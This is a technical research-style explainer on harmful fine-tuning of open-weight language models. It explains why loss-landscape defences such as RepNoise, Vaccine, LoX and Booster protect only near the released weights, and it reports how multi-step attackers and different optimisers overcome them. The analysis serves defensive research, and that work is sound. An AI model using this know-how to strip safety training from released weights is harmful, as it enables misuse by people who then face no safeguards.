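# Single-step loss-landscape guarantees and multi-step attackers in fine-tuning defences

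## Open weights, harmful fine-tuning and what a defence promises

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Developers normally give such a model safety training before release so that it refuses requests for help with, for example, fraud or weapons. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains the released weights on harmful questions paired with full answers to make the model comply with such requests. Several research groups have proposed defences built into the weights themselves. The defender tries to set the parameters so that harmful training makes no progress, takes too long to be worthwhile, or ruins the model.

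The defence has to be built into the weights because most other safeguards stop working once the weights are released. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. Users can also switch off any filter released with an open-weight model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

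### How training moves a model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine what it predicts. The loss measures how bad those predictions are on some set of texts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

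The meaning of a loss depends on which texts it is averaged over. Harmful loss is the average prediction error on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. A model that reliably refuses has a high harmful loss, and a low value means the model readily gives such answers. Capability loss is the average prediction error on ordinary useful tasks, and a low value means the model is still useful.

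The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves the parameters a short way against their slopes. With θₜ for all the parameters after t steps, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which scales the length of the step, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ).

In a toy model with one parameter w and the loss (w − 3)², the loss at w = 0 is 9 and the slope is −6. A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves w to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76, and further steps bring w slowly closer to 3. With η = 1, the step overshoots to w = 6, where the loss is 9 again, and with any larger η the loss rises at every step. Real models behave less neatly, but an attacker still needs a learning rate high enough to avoid wasting time and low enough to avoid wrecking the model.

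In practice, training computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, does more than the formula above. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step length. Two optimisers can start from the same weights with the same data and follow different trajectories, the sequences of weights that training passes through.

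Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small correction. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W of size d × k with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA with r = 16 adjusts about 131,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the released model. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

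An attacker loses little by using LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but did worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity or when batches were large. A harmful dataset of a few thousand examples would usually be well within that capacity.

### Why more training undoes safety training

Safety training mostly changes which responses a model gives and leaves its underlying knowledge in place. The most detailed evidence comes from very small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had built them in or trained them from scratch. In one experiment, they compiled into a network the ability to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different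 letter. They chose fine-tuning data in which the two counts always differed by a fixed amount, so the network could get every training answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Fine-tuning tended to produce this kind of thin addition, which they call a wrapper, and left the original ability intact.

They used three methods to check that the old ability was still there. Pruning a few weights or neurons could bring it back. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, could still recover the old answers. Fine-tuning again on the original kind of data restored the ability within a few gradient steps. They found supporting results in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

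A letter-counter is a long way from a chat model, so this is better evidence for a mechanism than for its size in practice. Still, work on larger models points the same way. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for fragile alignment: it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, it lives in a sparse set of parameters, and it slips back quickly because the pretraining data so far outweigh the alignment data. The wrapper description is also still current in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. On any of these accounts the attacker has a short way to go. Nobody needs to teach the model chemistry, only to stop it refusing. (A model that never learned the chemistry is another matter.)

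### Accidents and attackers

If safety training is this easy to remove, people may remove it by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets also degraded safety, though less than harmful data did. Newer measurements are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen chat models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and yes/no reading questions. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average.

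Showing that a defence prevents this sort of accident takes different evidence from showing that it resists a determined attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and harden safeguards, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers exist and vary in skill and budget. To prevent accidents, a defence needs to survive the training that ordinary users typically do, with common settings and no deliberate search for one that breaks it. To resist an attacker, it needs to survive every run within the attacker's budget, because one success is enough and the attacker can then share the result.

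A defence may achieve only the weaker aim. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that their own method slows training in the non-adversarial setting but that an informed attacker can undo it. Such a defence is still useful to a developer who worries about careless customers, but it does not support a claim about deliberate misuse.

### What counts as a successful attack

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who acts once, before release, and an attacker who then has full access to the weights and chooses the data, the objective (the loss to minimise), the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The defender can also spend longer on the defence, but must commit to one finished set of weights, and the attacker sees those weights before choosing an attack budget (steps, data and computing power).

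Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explicitly exclude from the threat model attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch or distil the released one by training a new model to imitate it. This exclusion is sensible because such attackers don't need to overcome the defence in the released weights.

What the attacker wants is a model that is harmful and still works. Write H(θ) for harmful loss and C(θ) for capability loss. The attack succeeds if, at some step t within the budget,

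H(θₜ) ≤ h and C(θₜ) ≤ c,

where h is low enough that the model answers harmful requests and c is low enough that its answers are worth having. Both inequalities must hold at the same step. A run that passes through a capable but still refusing model, and later through a compliant but incoherent one, has failed. On the other hand the attacker can save copies along the way and keep the best, so a defence has to deny success at every step within the budget and not only at the last one.

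A harmful but broken model therefore counts as a failed attack, so the defender can either keep H high or let H fall and make C rise with it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a defence called TAR, openly reports the second outcome, in that the model's general performance was also low where the defence held after an attack. The paper treats this as acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. However, honest users may also end up with a poor model if their training data contain some of the forbidden material.

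The joint condition also affects how researchers should measure an attack, because a broken model can look dangerous if they measure only harmfulness. Loss is convenient for theory because training acts on it directly, but experiments usually have an automated judge score the model's answers. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained one of their Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, it answered many safety questions with a single character, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

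### The immunization conditions

The practice of judging a defence by the attacker's training budget owes much to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). The paper builds on earlier work about making harmful training require more resources, and sets out four conditions for calling a model "immunized". The defender first picks a measure of harmfulness f, such as a toxicity classifier's score, and a maximum acceptable value φ.

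Resistance is the central condition, and it can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, f stays at or below φ however many training steps t the attacker runs. Under weak resistance, training eventually pushes f above φ, but only after some minimum number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker can run.

Stability requires that the immunized model, at release, perform harmless tasks about as well as the original. Generalization requires that resistance hold against harmful examples that the defender did not use. If the defender used samples of toxic text, for example, the attacker could use other toxic text from the same domain, or harmful questions and answers from a different one. Trainability requires that the immunized model learn harmless new tasks in about as many steps as the original. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues make trainability optional, since a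 model without it is still protected, but they warn that people who want to train the model for harmless purposes would then have a reason to remove the defence.

The text accompanying the definition of strong resistance describes protection against an unlimited number of training steps, but the formula covers only t in T, where T is the attacker's compute budget. Under the formula, a defence could be strongly resistant for a budget of 1,000 steps and fail at step 1,001. The four conditions also omit the model's capability after harmful training, since stability concerns the model at release and trainability concerns further training on harmless tasks. A defence that let the model become both harmful and incoherent would therefore violate resistance, even though it would defeat the attacker under the joint condition above. These problems don't invalidate the framework, but a claim of resistance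 is of little use without the attacker's budget and a check of the model's capability at the end of it.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues want defenders to test against learning rates from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model, using large datasets and many passes through them. They also want defenders to disclose when a defence breaks and to try adaptive attacks, which an attacker chooses with knowledge of the defence. Their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), not reinforcement learning.

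Strong resistance against an attacker with an unlimited budget is probably out of reach. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make harmful training sufficiently onerous. If they are right, a defence can only raise the number of steps and the amount of data and computing power an attacker needs, and a claim of protection is only as good as the evidence for how much is needed.

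The defender controls only θ₀, the released weights. Every later θₜ results from an update rule for which the attacker chooses the data, the learning rate and the optimiser. Defenders usually establish their protective property at θ₀, in a small region around it, or along a short simulated attack. A long enough training run may move the weights beyond all of these, which raises the question of whether a property of the released weights constrains where long training can go.

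## What the absence of a descent direction at one point rules out

A descent direction is a direction in parameter space along which a sufficiently small step lowers the loss. Several defences aim for released weights where the harmful loss has no descent direction, or only very shallow ones, so that the attacker's training has little slope to follow. That would constrain the attacker's first small step, but the result after a thousand steps depends on the shape of the loss elsewhere.

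Around the released weights θ₀, a step of length s in a direction v changes the harmful loss H by roughly

H(θ₀ + sv) − H(θ₀) ≈ s(g·v) + ½s²κ(v).

Here g is the gradient at θ₀, g·v is the slope along v, and κ(v) is the curvature along v, or how fast that slope changes. When g is not zero, the slope term dominates for small s, and a step directly against the gradient lowers the loss by about s times the gradient's length. So any non-zero gradient gives a descent direction, and no defence can make a sufficiently small, exact gradient step on harmful data raise the loss on those data. A defender can shrink the gradient or make it lead somewhere unhelpful to the attacker. But g and κ are values at θ₀, and the attacker's second step starts from a different point.

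*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) offers a common scale for comparing such properties. It defines the hitting time of an attack as the smallest number of updates after which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold, or infinity if it never does. A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time, derived from some property of the released weights. An attack-relative certificate covers one fully specified attack, and a robust certificate covers every attack in a wider family.

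Few defences have a certificate of either sort. Most defenders train the model to minimise a penalty, such as the drop in harmful loss after a simulated harmful step, and stop when the penalty is low. In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues wrote that no existing method for making weights resist training had theoretical guarantees. The properties below are therefore idealised versions of what defenders aim for, and a real defended model may have none of them exactly.

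### Zero gradients and small gradients

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts at a stationary point θ₀ never moves, because θ₁ = θ₀ − η·0 = θ₀ and every later step is the same. The hitting time is therefore infinite, but only for an attack that trains on exactly the defender's data, averages over all of it at every step, and adds no noise. A different harmful dataset defines a different loss, whose gradient at θ₀ may not be zero. Even on the defender's data, a small batch can have a nonzero gradient. If two training examples give a parameter slopes of +1 and −1, the average is zero, but training on either one alone moves the parameter.

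A small gradient is a weaker property and probably closer to what minimising a penalty achieves. Suppose harmful loss depends on a single parameter x through

L(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ),

which is close to 1 for very negative x and close to 0 for large positive x. The defender releases the model at x = −6, on a plateau where L = 0.9975 and the downward slope is about 0.0025. With a learning rate of 10, the attacker's first step moves x by about 0.025 and lowers the loss by about 0.00006. Anyone who measured only that step would conclude that harmful training does almost nothing.

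The slope grows as x rises, so each step is a little longer than the one before. If we treat training as continuous, the time to get from x = −a to x = 0, where the loss is 0.5, is

t = (eᵃ + 2a − e⁻ᵃ)/η.

For a = 6 and η = 10, this is about (e⁶ + 12)/10, or 42 steps. Applying the update rule one step at a time takes 44. The loss is still 0.995 after 22 steps and 0.96 after 40, which gives little indication that it will drop to about 0.35 over the last four steps.

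A defender could respond by releasing the model further back on the plateau. From x = −9 the same attack takes about 812 steps, and from x = −12 about 16,000, because every three units multiply the time by roughly e³, or 20. This delay depends on the attacker's optimiser. Adam roughly divides out the size of recent gradients, so its step length depends much less on how steep the loss is. An idealised optimiser that always moves x by 0.1 in the downhill direction needs 60 steps from −6, 90 from −9 and 120 from −12. It is slower than plain gradient descent from −6 but more than a hundred times faster from −12. A small gradient limits the attacker's progress only if there is also a limit on how far the attacker moves per unit of gradient.

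The size of a gradient also depends on how the model's parameters represent its function. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a model that multiplies an input X, always +1 or −1, by two parameters a and b, and an attacker who wants the output to equal X. The attacker's loss is ½(ab − 1)². Any release with a = 0 outputs zero for every input, whatever b is. From (a, b) = (0, 1), one gradient step with learning rate 1 reaches (1, 1) and zero loss. From (0, 0.01), the same step lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.4999. The two releases behave identically, and an attacker can turn the second into the first by multiplying b by 100 before training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore require a robust bound to hold for the fastest-training equivalent version of the model that an attacker can reach with little compute.

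### Saddle points

The gradient can be zero at a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A strict saddle has negative curvature along at least one direction, so it has a descent direction that can't be found from the gradient at that point.

The loss (x² − y²)/2 has a saddle at the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. A run that starts with y exactly zero converges to the saddle. If x starts at 0 and y at 0.0001, the first step lowers the loss by about 10⁻⁹, but y reaches 1 after about 97 steps. Starting y ten times closer to zero gives the defender only about 24 more steps.

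The product model also has such a point at (0, 0), where both slopes are zero. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues note that gradient descent stays there for ever. But the loss falls if a and b grow together, and the curvature in that direction is −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, a tiny disturbance in that direction therefore initially grows by 10 per cent per step, as y does above.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) showed in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that exact balance of this kind almost never happens by chance. They assume a twice-differentiable loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and a constant learning rate below 1/ℓ. Gradient descent from a random starting point then has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. In the two-parameter example, only points on the line y = 0 lead to the saddle, and a line has no area. In general, the points near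 a strict saddle that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. The limit on the learning rate makes each update reversible, so the set of all starting points that reach that surface, after any number of steps, also has zero volume.

This version covers at most countably many saddles, but rewriting a neural network's parameters can turn one stationary point into a continuous curve of them. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to non-isolated stationary points.

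However, a defender chooses the weights deliberately and could in principle place them exactly on the surface that leads to the saddle. The attacker can make the starting point random again by adding a random perturbation too small to affect the model's behaviour. The theorem then applies, but it does not bound the number of steps needed to escape, which can be very large. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth loss on which gradient descent passes one saddle after another. It gets closer to each saddle than it did to the one before, so each escape takes longer by a constant factor. With as many saddles as parameters, the total number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even from a random start.

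Repeated small disturbances remove the problem. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, studied gradient descent that adds a small random kick when the gradient becomes very small, at most once in a fixed number of steps. Around a saddle, the starting points from which descent remains stuck form a thin band, or in higher dimensions a thin and possibly bent pancake. A random kick is unlikely to land inside it. The method reaches, with high probability, a point where the gradient is at most ε long and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the curvature changes. The number of steps is at most of order

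(ℓ(f₀ − f*)/ε²) · log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)),

where f₀ is the starting loss, f* the lowest possible loss, Δ an upper estimate of the gap between them, d the number of parameters and δ the permitted probability of failure. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the classical bound for reaching a small gradient. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves a similar result for training on random batches, with a slower rate of order 1/ε⁴.

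These bounds are a poor guide to how long an attack on a language model would take. For a model with d = 8 billion parameters, (ln d)⁴ is already about 270,000. The theorems also concern escape from saddles, and after leaving one, a run may settle in a minimum where the model still refuses. They do show that a zero gradient alone does not guarantee lasting protection.

### Minima with high harmful loss

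At a strict local minimum of the harmful loss, every other setting of the weights nearby has a higher loss. If the loss there is still high, the defender has removed every descent direction, and any small enough step makes the model worse at giving harmful answers. This is a much stronger property than a zero gradient, and it can also constrain long training.

Near a minimum at x = 0 with curvature h, the loss is about ½hx² above its lowest value, and gradient descent follows

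xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)xₜ.

The distance from the minimum shrinks at every step if the learning rate η is below 2/h, where h is the curvature. At exactly 2/h the run jumps back and forth without getting closer, and above 2/h it moves further away with each step. For h = 4 the threshold is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.4 shrinks a displacement of 0.01 by 40 per cent per step, however long the attacker trains. At 0.6 the displacement grows by 40 per cent per step and passes 1 after 14 steps, if the parabola still describes the loss that far out.

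With many parameters, the largest curvature sets the threshold learning rate above which a run leaves a minimum, so a minimum that is very sharp in even one direction is easy to leave. The run may then land on a slope that leads to a harmful and capable model, or the large steps may ruin the model. Noise from small batches can also carry a run over a low rim at a learning rate below that threshold. Minima with high loss are hard to find, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues regard them as rare.

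### Regions, detours and simulated attacks

A neighbourhood guarantee is a property that the defender has established for all weights within some distance r of the released ones, for example

H(θ) ≥ h₁ whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r.

In a flat neighbourhood, H barely changes anywhere, so the harmful loss stays high for as many steps as the run stays inside. If no step is longer than s, a run starting at the centre of a neighbourhood of radius r needs at least r/s steps to leave. On the plateau above, the loss is at least 0.95 everywhere within 3 units of x = −6, and steps inside that region are at most about 0.45 long, which guarantees the defender 7 steps. The actual run leaves on its 41st step, and its loss falls below 0.5 on its 44th.

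Testing random directions in the neighbourhood doesn't show how the loss behaves in every direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights with almost no change in performance, until at some distance their abilities collapse. In the worst directions, however, the loss was consistently sharp, and adversarial fine-tuning moved along nearly those directions. This gap is unsurprising in high dimensions. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a random direction typically has only about a hundred-thousandth of its length along any one chosen direction, so a defender could sample random changes for a long time without testing the one an attacker's gradient would find. Chen and colleagues also use the size of the basin to bound how much any fine-tuning, adversarial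 or not, can degrade performance. The value of this neighbourhood guarantee against an attacker depends on how large the basin is in the attacker's direction.

A gradient step can also lead away from a known harmful model θ*. If θ₀ is the released weights and g is the gradient of the harmful loss there, this happens when −g·(θ* − θ₀) is negative. The attacker's first small step then lowers the harmful loss but increases the distance to θ*. Training may still reach θ* later. For example, θ* might lie a quarter-turn to the left of θ₀ in a circular valley, with a ridge in between and a valley floor that falls steadily to the right. Training then goes right, moves away from θ* for the first third of the path, and reaches it after three quarters of a turn. It might also reach a different harmful model on the way. The initial direction doesn't determine whether either of these happens.

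Under a finite-horizon guarantee, H(θₜ) ≥ h₁ at every step t from 0 to K of a simulated attack. Unlike a property of θ₀ alone, the guarantee accounts for how the gradient changes during the attack. But it covers only the trajectories the defender simulated, and an attacker with different data or a different learning rate may leave them at the first update. It also does not extend beyond step K. On the plateau, a 40-step simulation with learning rate 10 would correctly show the loss staying above 0.95, but the loss would fall to 0.35 at step 44.

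### From a local guarantee to a successful attack

The plateau also shows why none of these local properties determines whether the model eventually becomes harmful. A second loss could be identical to L for every x up to −3 and then level off smoothly at 0.9. Both losses would have the same value, slope and curvature at x = −6, the same flat neighbourhood, and the same 40-step simulation. The first 41 updates of the attack would also be identical, but three steps later the model with loss L becomes harmful, while the other never does. Any test the defender restricts to x ≤ −3 gives the same result for both, so passing it implies neither lasting protection nor eventual failure.

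To conclude that a particular attacker will defeat a particular defence, one needs more:

1. The defender established protection only on some set S of weights: a single point, a region, or the points along a simulated attack.
2. The attacker can afford to leave S.
3. Weights that are both harmful and capable exist outside S, and the attacker's training can reach them within the budget.
4. Nothing restores the protection after release.

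The first premise describes the field fairly well. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each protects a bounded region, defined by the internal representations present when the defender trained the model, a short simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. They add that with enough training the model moves beyond what the defence covers. This is plausible but needs experimental support, because a run in a true minimum with a low learning rate would stay there. Protection may also extend much further than the defender checked. In their tests, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of four models throughout the longest attack they ran, though that model was also less capable. They also present the plateau as only one possible mechanism, and have not established it for every defence that tries to block harmful learning.

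The defender's most reasonable reply is that making it expensive to leave S may be enough, which is the weak resistance of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. That depends on the price of a step. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Very roughly, that is a cent per step, so an attacker with $10,000 could run a million. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for resistance to tampering, repeats an observation that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. At a cent per step, several hundred steps would deter almost nobody. A defence that reliably required millions would be a much stronger deterrent, but only if the attacker's best optimiser also needed that many. On the plateau, moving the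 release from −6 to −12 multiplied the number of steps needed by nearly 400 for plain gradient descent but only doubled it for the optimiser with fixed steps.

The third premise is that harmful weights exist and that an attacker can reach them from the defended release. Existence is usually easier to establish. If a defender starts from an ordinary model and changes only its weights, harmful weights exist for the same architecture, because an attacker could have produced them by fine-tuning the ordinary model. Reaching them from the defended release is harder, and the premise may fail if the model no longer has the dangerous capability. The attacker then has to teach it the missing knowledge and may lack the data or computing power.

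The product model shows that the absence of a capability at release does not by itself ensure slow recovery. At (0, 1) its output is always zero and contains no information about the right answer, yet one step of training recovers the task completely. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a lower bound that covers every model and relies only on the absence of such information cannot exceed one step. Recovery is this fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only needs to pass it on. A model that never saw the subject is unlikely to be that close to knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, although related biology in its training data might considerably reduce what it has to learn. The objection therefore still holds as a claim about how much particular models have left to learn.

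The last premise holds for most open releases because nobody can recall the copies, so a broken defence stays broken, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges. A provider who runs fine-tuning as a service can intervene during training, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic schemes that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. Both give up the unrestricted access that makes a model open-weight. A better objection is that the loss surface itself may restore the protection, but this depends on the step size η, which the attacker chooses. The gradient around a true minimum pulls the weights back after every disturbance only when η is below the threshold of 2/h.

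## Defences that shape the released weights or one step from them

Most defences that aim for a local property of the released weights add a penalty to ordinary safety training. Write A(θ) for the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, together with whatever terms keep the model useful. The defender minimises

A(θ) + λP(θ),

where the penalty P is low when the weights have some protective property and λ sets how heavily it counts. Some penalties depend only on the model at θ. Others depend on slightly perturbed copies of it, or on the weights one harmful training step away.

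Developers usually test a defended model against the kind of attack that a fine-tuning service faces. They train it on a harmless task with some harmful examples mixed in, then ask it new harmful questions. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers that an automated moderation model flags. An attacker who holds the weights can leave out the harmless data, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety for an open release than for a service.

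### Replacing harmful information with noise

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes on the way from its input to its prediction. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. Zloczower and colleagues write this type of objective as

A(θ) − βH(θ) + γR(θ).

The middle term raises the harmful loss directly. R measures how far the activations on harmful text are from noise. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two sets of points and is near zero when they seem to come from the same distribution.

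The defence is meant to shrink the gradient. For one layer, the gradient is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal from the layers above, averaged over the examples. If the inputs are noise centred on zero and unrelated to the error, most of these products cancel. But a match between distributions doesn't guarantee that the activations are unrelated to the text. The model could map each harmful text to its own fixed point, and the points together could look like noise while still identifying every text. Fine-tuning can also change the layers that produce the noise so that they stop producing it. In the product model above, one training step recovered the task from a release that contained no information about the answer.

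Developers of rival defences have reported mixed results for RepNoise. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a harmful score of 32.1 with RepNoise and 33.7 without it after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models trained on harmful examples only. On one dataset, RepNoise cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 55 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In three of the paper's other four runs with RepNoise, the model's output degraded too badly to score, which counts as a failed attack. Rivals have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so these results may understate RepNoise's effectiveness.

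### Refusals that survive a perturbation

Vaccine, VAA and sharpness-aware unlearning look at a neighbourhood. In the general form that Zloczower and colleagues give, the defender minimises the worst value of A that a bounded perturbation δ can produce:

max A(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so these methods approximate it. If a is the gradient of A, a small perturbation δ changes A by about a·δ. For perturbations of size at most ρ, this change is largest at δ = ρa/‖a‖, where A rises by about ρ‖a‖. Training on the perturbed loss therefore roughly amounts to training on A + ρ‖a‖, which penalises the slope of the refusal loss. If the loss is strongly curved, the worst perturbation may be elsewhere, so completing training doesn't establish a neighbourhood guarantee.

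Vaccine perturbs the activations instead of the weights. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on refusal data, so Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing under such shifts. A variant called T-Vaccine saves memory by perturbing only selected layers. VAA perturbs the weights and puts extra emphasis on whichever group of refusal examples the model currently handles worst. Sharpness-aware unlearning applies weight perturbation to unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. It was designed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, and it trains the unlearning loss to stay low under bounded changes to the weights.

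LoX needs no further training. The defender subtracts the weights before safety training from the weights after it, keeps the main directions of this difference, and moves the model further along them:

θ₀ = θ_safe + c · main part of (θ_safe − θ_before),

where c sets how far to go. The hope is that the model ends up deeper inside a flat region in which it refuses, so an attacker has further to travel. The formula contains no harmful data and no simulated attack. It relies on the safety direction still being the right one beyond the point where safety training stopped.

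A model can refuse robustly and still have a large harmful gradient. Suppose it gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of p = 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to that word's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is −(1 − p), or −0.99. The steepest possible slope is −1, so the gradient at the output of a confidently refusing model is almost as large as it can be. The model's protection comes from its distance to the edge of the region in which it refuses.

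In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how short that distance can be. They trained an aligned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. From step 60 to step 600 the distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. A guarantee that this model refuses everywhere within 0.9 units would therefore have been false. Unrestricted training on a harmless task, judging whether film reviews were positive, moved the weights more than 2 units, over twice as far. A similar experiment that penalised changes to the activations gave harmful scores of 12 and 59 at nearly the same average shift. Both experiments used an ordinary aligned model, and training against perturbations might enlarge the safe region, but it would have to do so in every direction an attacker can find.

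In the tests by Huang, Hu and colleagues, Vaccine helped against small attacks. It lowered the harmful score from 13.6 to 4.5 with 500 fine-tuning examples, from 33.7 to 28.3 with 1,000, and only from 75.3 to 73.8 with 2,500. This is roughly what one would expect if the defence covers a bounded region of weights and a larger attack moves the model out of it. VAA, which belongs to the same family, is the defence that held on one of four models in the long attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, so the family a defence belongs to doesn't determine how long it lasts.

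### Penalising one harmful step

Booster works on the harmful loss itself. The defender simulates one step of harmful training, of fixed length s, and penalises the progress it makes:

P(θ) = H(θ) − H(θ − s g/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of H at θ. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives the step the same length whether the slope is steep or shallow. With κ for the curvature of H along the gradient, the expansion from the previous section gives

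P(θ) ≈ s‖g‖ − ½s²κ.

For a short step the first term dominates, so minimising P mostly means shrinking the gradient at the released weights.

On the plateau L(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ), a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.00026 from x = −6 and by 0.000013 from x = −9. Moving the released weights from x = −6 to x = −9 therefore cuts the penalty by a factor of 20. As before, plain gradient descent then takes roughly 20 times as long, but the fixed-step optimiser takes only 50% longer.

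The curvature term can also make the penalty low. If H is a symmetric valley whose lowest point is 0.05 away, a step of 0.1 lands at the same height on the other side and P is zero, but a step half as long reaches the bottom. A low penalty at one step length therefore doesn't ensure that the gradient is small or that other step lengths make no progress.

Training on P exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, because the end of the simulated step depends on g. Huang, Hu and colleagues ignore that dependence and use the difference between two ordinary gradients,

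∇P ≈ g(θ) − g(θ′), with θ′ = θ − s g/‖g‖.

For small s, this difference is s times the gradient of ‖g‖, so the shortcut still moves the weights towards values where the harmful gradient is smaller. Each training step needs three gradients instead of one, and safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss over a simulated step and does not require the loss itself to be high. Huang, Hu and colleagues first tried to maximise the harmful loss after that step, but training became unstable and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Penalising only the drop avoided this. Their defended model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary aligned model, but its loss fell more slowly during the attack and so became the higher of the two.

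The main test of Booster applied the defence to Llama-2-7B using 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples for 2,000 steps. Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 when a tenth of the examples were harmful, and from 61.7 to 25.5 when a fifth were. It did not reduce accuracy on the harmless task. With 2,500 examples and 5,000 steps, the harmful score was 50.9 with Booster and 75.3 without. On a set of general instructions, where training ran for about 7,000 steps, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7 to 36.7, though the different task may be responsible as well as the longer training.

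Booster was sensitive to its settings. With s = 0.1 the harmful score was 8.3, but with s = 0.5 it was 72.4, far worse than with no defence. Fifty harmful examples were enough to build the defence, but with twenty the score was still 54. Results also varied with the model. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, Booster lowered the score only from 67.8 to 59.8.

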